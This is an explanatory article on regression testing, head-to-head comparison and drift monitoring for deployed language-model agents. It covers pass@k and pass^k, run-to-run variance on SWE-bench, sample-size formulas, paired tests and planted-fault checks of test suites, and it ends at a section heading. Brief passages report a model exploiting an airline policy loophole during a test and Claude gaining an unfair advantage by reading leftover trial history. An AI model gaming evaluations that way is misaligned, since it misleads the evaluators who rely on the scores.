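# Regression testing, head-to-head comparison and drift monitoring for deployed language-model agents

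## What each of the three practices compares

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that gives it instructions and tools so that it can carry out a job in many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. An agent can succeed at a job one day and fail at it the next, sometimes by chance and sometimes because something it depends on has changed, so the teams that run agents test them repeatedly. In regression testing, a team re-runs a fixed set of tests after changing something. In a head-to-head comparison, or bake-off, it runs two or more candidates on the same tests to choose one. In drift monitoring, it repeats a measurement over weeks or months to find out whether the agent has changed even though the team did not change it.

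An online shop might use an agent that answers customers' messages, looks up orders, verifies who is writing, reads the returns policy and issues refunds. The shop's team has written 50 test cases for it. Over the agent's life, the team will want to know whether a change they made broke anything, which candidate they should use, and whether the agent has changed although they changed nothing. Each question requires a different comparison, even if the team uses the same 50 test cases for all three.

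### The parts of a test

The software around the model is the *harness*. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its context, which is the text the model has to work with at each step. The *agent* is the model and the harness together, a definition that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses, and a test score belongs to the pair. If the shop moves the same model into a different harness, the score may move too. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, divides the agent more finely, into the prompt, the tools, the model with its version and sampling settings, and the orchestration logic that controls the order of steps. A team can change any of these four on its own. (Testers also say "harness" for the software that runs the tests. Anthropic calls that an evaluation harness.)

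A *task* is one test case with a success criterion, for example handling a customer's request to return a water bottle from a delivered order. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. A *run* is one pass through the whole suite of tasks, normally with one trial each, so a run of the shop's suite has 50 trials.

The *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passed. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the ticket's status is "resolved", that the refund went through, and that the agent used its tools for verifying identity and sending a confirmation. A second language model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy. The refund check matters most, because an agent can tell a customer that the money is on its way when the database contains no refund.

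*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark along these lines, with 50 tasks in its airline portion. A language model plays the customer. The agent uses a set of tools to work on a small database and must follow a written policy. At the end of each trial, grader code checks whether the database matches the single final state that counts as correct, and whether the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for. The trial passes only if both checks succeed.

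### Three comparisons

A *regression* is a loss of quality caused by a change to the agent. The term "regression testing" is older than language models. Course notes from Simon Fraser University quote Fred Brooks, who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that after each fix one should in theory re-run every earlier test case, which "is very costly". Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt to make the agent firmer about late returns. The team keeps the model, tools, tasks and graders the same, runs the 50 tasks, and compares the result with that of the old prompt. The old result is the *baseline*, the earlier or rival result against which a team judges a new one. If the team also replaced the model, it could not tell which change had lowered the score.

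A regression suite consists of tasks that the agent already handles. Anthropic expects the agent to pass nearly all of them, so a drop in the score indicates that the agent has gotten worse. Such a suite is a poor choice for a head-to-head comparison, which needs tasks that some candidates fail, because two candidates that pass every task get the same score.

In a *bake-off*, the baseline is a rival's result. The team runs the candidates at the same time, because an older score may reflect a harness or a provider's service that has since changed. The team also has to decide whether a candidate is a model alone or a model with its harness. If it wants a new model for its existing harness, it changes only the model. A team choosing between two finished products compares each model and harness together, so it cannot attribute the winner's score to the model alone.

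An *A/B test* compares versions of the agent on live users. The team randomly assigns each customer to a single version and compares outcomes, such as whether customers complete their return or come back later. In a bake-off, by contrast, every candidate attempts every task. Anthropic says an A/B test takes days or weeks to produce a clear result, and the team can test only versions it is willing to put in front of customers.

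*Drift* is a change over time in how the agent handles the same inputs when its deployer has changed nothing. The shop checks for it by running the same tasks on the same agent at intervals and comparing each result with the earlier ones. A single earlier run is a weak baseline, because scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Anthropic recommends running a regression suite continuously to catch drift, so the same 50 tasks can be used for both regression testing and drift monitoring. A run is a regression test if the team has changed the agent since the last run; otherwise it is a drift check.

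| | Regression testing | Bake-off | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did our change break anything? | Which candidate should we use? | Has the agent changed although we changed nothing? |
| What stays fixed | Tasks, graders, and every part of the agent except the one under change | Tasks, graders and period of testing; often the harness | Tasks, graders, and every part of the agent that the team controls |
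| What varies | The team's own change, such as a new prompt | The model, the harness or both | The date |
| Baseline | The result of the version now in use | The rival candidates' results | The same agent's earlier results |
| When | After each change, before release | When a new model or product becomes available | On a schedule |
| Decision | Release the change or block it | Adopt one candidate | Investigate, contact the provider, or switch versions |

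### One success, or success every time

Because trials vary, an agent's success can be measured in more than one way. *Pass@1* is the chance that one trial succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can try several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits the refund agent, since three customers with the same complaint should all get their money.

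Yao and colleagues, who proposed pass^k, calculate it separately for each task and then average over tasks. If a task had n trials and c of them succeeded, their estimates for that task are:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction on the left is the share of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. If three of four trials succeed, there are four possible groups of three, and only one excludes the failed trial, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because every group of three includes at least one success. Both estimates are rough because they come from only four trials.

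Pass^3 has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose the shop's agent always succeeds at 25 of its tasks and succeeds half the time at the other 25. Its average success rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, which is about 56%, rather than the 42% that comes from cubing 75%. A team therefore cannot work out how consistent its agent is from the overall pass rate alone; it needs several trials of each task. Bhardwaj calculates that one regression check with 100 trials of each of 50 test scenarios, or 5,000 trials in total, would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for a complex trial on a leading model. One trial per scenario would cost $250 to $750.

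### From trial results to a release decision

A *gate* is the rule that turns a suite's results into a decision to release or block a change. The strictest gate allows no loss. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes one for an agent that takes food orders. The team stores a pass rate for each group of tests and blocks any change that drops a group below its stored rate. This rule is practical because those tests don't call a language model, so identical code gives identical results.

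When a test runs the model, an unchanged agent can fail a task by chance, so the gate needs some tolerance. The simplest gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, releases a candidate if its pass rate is no more than three percentage points below the baseline. On 50 tasks, three points is one and a half tasks, so the shop could release a candidate that passes one task fewer than the baseline, but not two. Bhardwaj's gate has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that call for more trials. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) sets fixed thresholds for separate categories of risk. In its example of a coding assistant, one category requires a pass rate above 95% and another allows no security violations. The shop might likewise accept clumsy wording in a few tasks but no refunds to the wrong person.

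The phrase "false pass" can refer to a mistake by a grader or by a gate. A grader's mistake concerns one trial. A *false pass* is wrong work that the grader passed, and a *false fail* is correct work that it failed. The *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong work that the grader passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a possible false pass in their benchmark, because an agent can issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. Anthropic describes something close to a false fail, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test required, but the test counted this as a failure.

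A gate judges a version of the agent as a whole, and it can make two kinds of error. It can pass a version that is worse, which is a *missed regression*, or flag one that is no worse, which is a *false alarm*. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, propose testing a gate for both errors before relying on it, by checking how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed and how large a regression has to be before the gate detects it.

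Notation in the literature is inconsistent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses "gate" for a check on a single piece of work, and α for the chance that this check accepts something defective. Bhardwaj uses α for the chance of a false alarm about a version, which is the opposite kind of error.

A gate can still be useful with a mediocre grader. Suppose the shop's grader passes a fifth of all wrong work and never fails correct work, and a new prompt lowers the agent's true success rate from 90% to 80%. The measured rates will on average be 92% and 84%, so the loss appears as eight points instead of ten and is harder to detect. A more serious problem arises when a change produces a kind of failure that the grader cannot recognise. If the new prompt causes the agent to skip the customer's confirmation, and the grader checks only the database, the score will not change and no choice of threshold will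 help. Even with a perfect grader, a worse version can pass by luck.

### What can change under a deployed agent

Six things can change: the prompt, the harness code, the tools, the model version, the hardware and software the provider runs the model on, and users' requests. The shop controls the first three if it wrote them itself, but many teams now rent them. One OpenAI service runs the harness for the customer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), on October 30 the company made that harness compact long conversations in the background by default to save space. In September, Google (2026) replaced its ready-made Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had different names and parameters, and set the old version to shut down 18 days later.

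The name that a team's code sends to the provider determines whether the model can change without a change to the code. A *pinned version* always refers to the same model, while a *floating alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer model at any time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" got a new model on October 7, 2026 and another on November 24. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. A team can use those two weeks for regression testing by running its suite on the new model, but if it misses the email, it will encounter the change as drift.

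The spelling of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated release of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned. Pinned names also expire. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, then retired it eight weeks later and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to use pinned versions and run their own evaluations.

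A provider can still change the serving system behind a pinned model. Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) constant for the lifetime of a pinned name, but the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the code that samples the model's output can all change. Anthropic warns that these changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, received images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to re-run their evaluations. If the shop's agent had used one of these models to inspect photographs of damaged goods, it would probably have improved overnight, which also counts as drift. Chishti and colleagues point out that a deployer has difficulty telling from outside whether a change in behaviour comes from new weights, a new safety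 policy, the serving system or ordinary randomness.

*Input drift* is a change in users' requests while the agent stays the same. After the holidays, for example, the shop may get many customers returning gifts without a receipt, a case that the 50 tasks in its suite barely cover. The agent's success rate with real customers may then fall for weeks while its score on the suite doesn't change, because the suite still contains the same tasks. The team has to look at live conversations to notice the drift.

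## How much an unchanged agent's score varies: 120 repeated runs of a coding benchmark

A team comparing two versions of an agent, two rival products or one agent on two dates needs to know how much an unchanged agent's score can vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real issues in Python projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the project's code. Automated tests then check whether the edit works. Most papers that report a score on such benchmarks base it on a single run.

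### Twelve configurations, ten runs each

The study tested three models, each in two harnesses. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Nano-agent is a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is a more elaborate one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model.

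The researchers also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory it should give the same output every time. They tested every pairing of model and harness at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. This gave 12 configurations, each run ten times, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 trials.

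The table gives the average pass rate over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
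| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for instance, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its recommended temperature. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is better for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

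At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent will then differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run each. But some effects in the table are far too large to be chance, such as the loss of more than 28 points for Devstral-2 when it was switched from nano-agent to R2E-Gym.

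The overall score also doesn't show how much results on individual tasks vary between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five trials) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (five successes in five trials) of 15.5%. The difference between the last two means that, in five trials, the agent would pass some and fail others on about 37% of the tasks.

These agents solved between a sixth and two thirds of the benchmark, and the scores of stronger agents can vary less. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), an agent built on the model MiniMax M2.5 scored between 79.6% and 80.6% in five runs on the same 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The amount of variation differs even among recent commercial models. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents work on 32 web applications, the standard deviation of the grade over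 three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The paper cautions that three runs give only a coarse estimate.

The variation can be much larger on other benchmarks. *AgentSWE* (2026) scored the same unmodified starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations from 4.5 to 20.8. A team therefore has to measure the spread for its own agent and suite. The spread also depends on the number of tasks. With the same mix of easy and hard tasks, a suite of 50 has about three times the spread of a suite of 500.

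### Why runs differ at temperature 0

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores for any of the six pairings, and the spread was larger in four. This is good evidence that temperature 0 does not make scores repeatable, but only weak evidence that it makes them less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

Part of the reason is that computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

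Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, attributes the varying order of addition to changes in batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this is faster. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's prompt may produce slightly different token probabilities at different moments. When two tokens are almost tied, the top one can change. A common theory instead blamed the many parallel processors in a graphics chip, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Horace He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was exactly the same each time.

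To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A team that rents a model through a provider's interface cannot install such kernels. Even a team that can install them may see its agent vary, because the tools it calls can return different results or take different amounts of time.

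One changed token alters every later input to an agent's model. Bjarnason and colleagues illustrate this with a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. Two runs cannot prove that the difference in wording decided the outcome, because later steps could also have varied.

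Most runs of the same task diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature, and by the 56th at temperature 0. Many commercial harnesses compact the conversation history, but neither harness in the study did, so the study did not measure how compaction affects the spread in scores.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change an agent's pass rate. It cut DeepSWE-preview's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. If customers use an agent at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 may therefore misstate how well it performs for them.

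### How many runs a comparison needs

Since the variation persists, a team has to average over repeated runs. Suppose the team runs two versions of an agent n times each and compares their average scores. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, each average has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²/n. The square root of this, σ√(2/n), is the *standard error* of the difference, which describes how much the difference would vary if the team repeated the comparison many times.

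The team then chooses how often it will accept a false alarm. If the answer is 5% of the time (α = 0.05), it should treat a difference as real only when it exceeds z<sub>α/2</sub> = 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would still go undetected half the time, because chance pushes the measured difference below the true one as often as above it. To detect a true difference δ with a *statistical power* of 1 − β, the team needs δ to be another z<sub>β</sub> standard errors larger. For 80% power, z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84. So δ must equal (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the number of runs of each version:

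$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 1.5 points, a difference of 1 point requires 2 × 2.8² × 1.5², which rounds up to 36 runs of each version. A difference of 2 points requires nine. Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for the lowest, median and highest spreads they observed:

| Spread between runs (σ) | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
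| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a one-point difference between two versions would take 36 runs of each, or 36,000 trials. At the study's average token use, those trials would use about 15 billion tokens.

The entries of one or two runs are valid only if the team already knows σ. One run of each version gives no information about the spread. With two runs of each, the team could estimate σ from its four results, but that estimate would be so imprecise that the threshold for a real difference would have to rise from 1.96 to 4.3 standard errors. At a true spread of 1.5 points, the team would detect a 5-point difference only about 45% of the time, instead of the 80% the formula is meant to give. With nine runs the problem nearly disappears, and one extra run makes up for it.

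A team can get σ from earlier runs of the same suite, but it needs more of them than one might expect. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point difference anywhere from 17 to about 118. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a more efficient method that uses the results of individual tasks. If task i has a success rate of p<sub>i</sub> and its trials are independent of the others, the spread of the score over N tasks is

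$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,(1-p_i)}$$

Tasks that always pass or always fail add nothing to the sum, while a task that passes half the time adds the most. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, Wang found that this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based on the five overall scores. A team should therefore store every task's result, even if it reports only the total.

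The formula for n covers one planned comparison between two versions. Ranking several agents, or checking results every day, creates more chances for a false alarm and needs more data.

### The same tasks again, or new tasks

A standard error can measure how much an agent's score would vary across reruns of the same suite, or how much it would vary across new sets of similar tasks. The two standard errors can differ by a factor of two or more.

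*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the second question by treating the tasks in a suite as a random sample from all the tasks that someone could have written. If each task either passes or fails, the standard error of a pass rate p on N tasks is the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/N). For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, which passed 31.4% of 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. But when Bjarnason and colleagues ran those 500 tasks ten times, the standard deviation of the pass rate across runs was only 1.0 point.

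The gap arises because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always solved 157 of the 500 tasks and never solved the other 343. Every run would score 31.4%, so the rerun spread would be zero. Scores on new sets of 500 tasks would still vary by the full 2.1 points, because some sets would contain more easy tasks than others. At the other extreme, if the agent had a 31.4% chance of solving each task, both figures would be 2.1 points. Real suites fall in between. In *AgentLens* (2026), 15 of 32 scenarios passed in all five runs, one failed in all five and 16 varied.

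For DeepSWE-preview, rerun noise made up roughly a quarter of the total variance, and the choice of tasks made up the rest. Averaging ten runs cuts the rerun variance to a tenth, so the average score on these 500 tasks has a standard error of 0.3 points. But the ten-run average still has a standard error of about 1.8 points as an estimate of how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, only slightly better than the 2.1 of a single run. To improve that estimate much further, the team would have to write more tasks.

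Miller uses the same split to argue against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the rerun noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 either way, so lowering the temperature only moves noise from the part that repeated trials can average out to the part they cannot.

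The binomial formula also assumes the tasks are independent. If the online shop's team writes ten versions of one refund request, an agent that handles the first will probably handle the others, so the ten tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. *Clustered* standard errors correct for this by adding the correlations within each group of related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

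The size of the effect depends on how alike the tasks in a group are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from only 12 code repositories. Across 129 agents' public results, differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance. Even so, a score on 40 tasks from two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks, which made it about as precise as a score on 26 random tasks. The effect was much stronger for school mathematics problems that came from templates. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

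Miller calculates his confidence intervals as the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, and it works well with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised suites have fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals and intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true value less than 95% of the time on small samples.

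Two and a half points of missing coverage may seem minor, but the simulations covered pass rates of all sizes, and the approximation is at its worst near 0 and 100%. A regression suite sits near 100% by design. If the shop's agent passes all 50 of its tasks, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as though the agent could never fail. If it passes 49, the interval extends to almost 102%. For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927:

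$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

With z = 1.96, 50 passes out of 50 give an interval from 93% to 100%, and 45 out of 50 give one from 79% to 96%. Both intervals show how little 50 trials can establish. Both also assume the tasks are independent, so a suite with many near-duplicates needs a wider interval or, better, more varied tasks.

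### Comparing two versions task by task

In a *paired comparison*, two versions attempt the same tasks, and a team averages the differences between their scores on each task. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the subtraction. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra trials.

In a single agent's score, differences between tasks can outweigh rerun noise, as they did for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. When two similar agents are compared on the same tasks, most of those differences cancel and the rerun noise remains. Wang made this paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified with two models trained differently from the same checkpoint, and found that the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from rerunning them. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints of each model raised the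 difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance, to 3.5.

Repeated trials are therefore especially useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. Their benefit is limited, though, because a new prompt may help with some tasks and hurt with others, and the balance could differ on new tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, moving from one to ten trials per question reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. After that, adding questions is more effective than adding trials.

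When each version gets one pass-or-fail trial per task, the standard paired test is *McNemar's test*, published in 1947. It counts only the flips, which are tasks that one version passed and the other failed. Suppose a team runs 200 tasks before and after a change, and 12 flip from pass to fail while 6 flip from fail to pass. The score has fallen by 3 points. If the change had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, and 18 flips would split at least this unevenly about 24% of the time. With 18 flips, the team would need a split of at least 14 to 4, a 5-point drop, to bring that probability below the usual threshold of 0.05.

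The coin-toss calculation is exact. A normal approximation is often used instead, and its plain version gives 0.16 for the same 18 flips, which makes the evidence against the change look stronger than it is. The approximation fails because 18 flips are a small sample, even though the suite has 200 tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues describe this problem. Both methods become unreliable if related tasks flip together, because the tosses are then no longer independent.

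Running 200 tasks once each cannot distinguish a real 3-point loss from chance, so a result of 0.24 does not show that the change was harmless.

Pairing also requires that both versions receive exactly the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one version would have worked on the original code repository and the other on a modified copy, which made the pairs invalid even though the tasks had the same names. Task-by-task results can also show when a lead rests on a single lucky or unlucky trial. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, entirely because it was ahead by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035.

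Individual flips are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the shop's agent has a 90% chance of success on each of its 50 tasks, and the team runs the suite twice without changing anything. The chance that a task flips, passing one run and failing the other, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. That makes nine flips on average, of which four or five are from pass to fail. If the team investigated every new failure, it would have at least one to investigate after 99% of its runs. If instead the agent always passed 45 tasks and always failed the other five, its score would also be 90%, but there would be no flips, and a single new failure would be worth investigating.

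With nine flips, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least eight are in the same direction. So one run of each version would reveal a regression only if the shop's agent lost a net seven tasks, or 14 points. To detect a 5-point loss with 80% power, the team would need about 12 runs (600 trials) of each version.

If a team re-runs only the failed tasks to save money and counts a task as passed when it succeeds on the second attempt, pass@1 becomes something close to pass@2. An agent with a 90% success rate would score 99%, and one that had fallen to 80% would score 96%, so a 10-point loss would appear as 3 points. A team that wants to look more closely at the flipped tasks should run both versions on them several more times and keep the new results separate from the suite's score.

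## Building a regression suite and testing it with planted faults

A regression suite can catch a fault only if the fault makes at least one of the suite's tasks fail more often. If no task uses the damaged part of the agent, extra trials will not help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent's test suite is adequate, so each team uses its own judgment. A team can check its suite by planting faults in the agent and counting how many the suite catches.

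### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team can find these failures in its bug tracker and support queue, and can add the checks its staff already make by hand before each release. A small suite is enough at first because changes to an agent early in its development tend to have large effects. Once the agent is mature, detecting smaller effects takes more tasks or harder ones.

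Two experts judging a trial independently should agree on whether it passed, and the task description should mention everything the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. Each task should have a *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every grader, which proves that the task is solvable. If a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

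The suite needs cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that require a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the online shop's suite contained only customers who deserve a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would get a perfect score.

Each trial should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history that earlier trials had left in a code repository. Leftover data can also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent takes food orders, at first reused one running copy of their software for several passes through the suite. Orders left over from one pass made tests of the order list fail in the next. These failures looked like effects of the planted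 faults until the researchers ran the suite twice with no fault and saw results change anyway.

Tasks that the agent often fails belong in a separate suite that measures progress. They can join the regression suite once the agent handles them reliably, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass three trials in a row about half the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time. A task added too early will cause false alarms.

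### Breaking one part of an ordering agent at a time

Zhang and colleagues divided the software around their agent's model into layers. For example, one layer matches a customer's words to catalogue items, and another decides whether to escalate a request. Each layer has its own *slice*, a group of tests that check only that layer and don't call the model. The agent passed all 238 tests in the suite's 19 slices.

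The researchers then replaced one layer at a time with a broken version and re-ran the suite. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate fell for the broken layer's own slice and for the whole suite.

| Damaged layer | Planted fault | Tests in its slice | Fall in the slice | Fall overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Never escalates | 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Intent signals | Returns nothing | 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
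| Defence scan | Allows everything | 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Out-of-scope filter | Never rejects | 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting of requests | Leaves text unchanged | 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 |
| Splitting into sub-goals | Finds no sub-goals | 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 |
| Catalogue matching | Finds no items | 21 | 95.2 | 26.5 |

The overall falls are small because the affected tests make up a small share of the suite. The out-of-scope filter accounts for 11 of the 238 tests, and four of those failed. Even if all 11 had failed, the overall pass rate would have dropped by less than 5 points.

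Zhang and colleagues argue that a team could dismiss such small falls as noise. That would not happen in this suite, which does not run the model and gives the same results every time. Here the slices were useful for showing where the fault was. In a suite that runs the model, a fall of 1.7 points could easily be chance, since two single runs of an unchanged coding agent typically differ by about that much.

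The damaged layer's own slice fell furthest in five of the seven experiments and was among the three worst in all seven. In the other two, the damaged layers were catalogue matching and intent signals, which supply information to other layers. Breaking catalogue matching lowered the scores of nine slices and made all six tests of the allergen blocklist fail. If many slices fall together, the team should suspect a component those slices share.

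The drop in each slice is unsurprising, because the researchers had written its tests to check the function they then broke. It is more informative that most other slices didn't change. The researchers repeated the experiments with 16 tests for a second business, Starbucks in Singapore. Every damaged layer's slice fell by 50 to 100 points, and in six of the seven experiments no other slice changed.

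The suite did much worse on real faults. The team had once tightened the rule that stops the agent from placing an order before the customer confirms it, and the fix went too far. In about half of the rounds during the affected period, the customer said "confirm" and the agent placed no order. People found the problem by reading conversations. The suite could not have caught it because the routing slice, which covers this rule, contained no tests. The researchers also restored two old bugs from the project's history, and neither changed any slice's score. Other old bugs would not have been a fair test because the team had written tests for them when it fixed them.

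The suite marks a slice with no tests as "uncovered" instead of giving it 100%, and four of its 23 slices had that label. A team cannot raise the score by deleting a slice's tests, because the gate treats a newly empty slice as a failure.

Tests that bypass the model cannot show whether the model makes good decisions. If a new prompt stopped the model from calling the tool that places orders, the code behind that tool would still pass its tests. Tests like these also cannot be used to assess long conversations or the tone of a reply. But 225 of them run in 2.4 seconds, while a real conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. Zhang and colleagues run these tests on every change, and run tests that use the model nightly or before a release.

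### Planted faults with the model running

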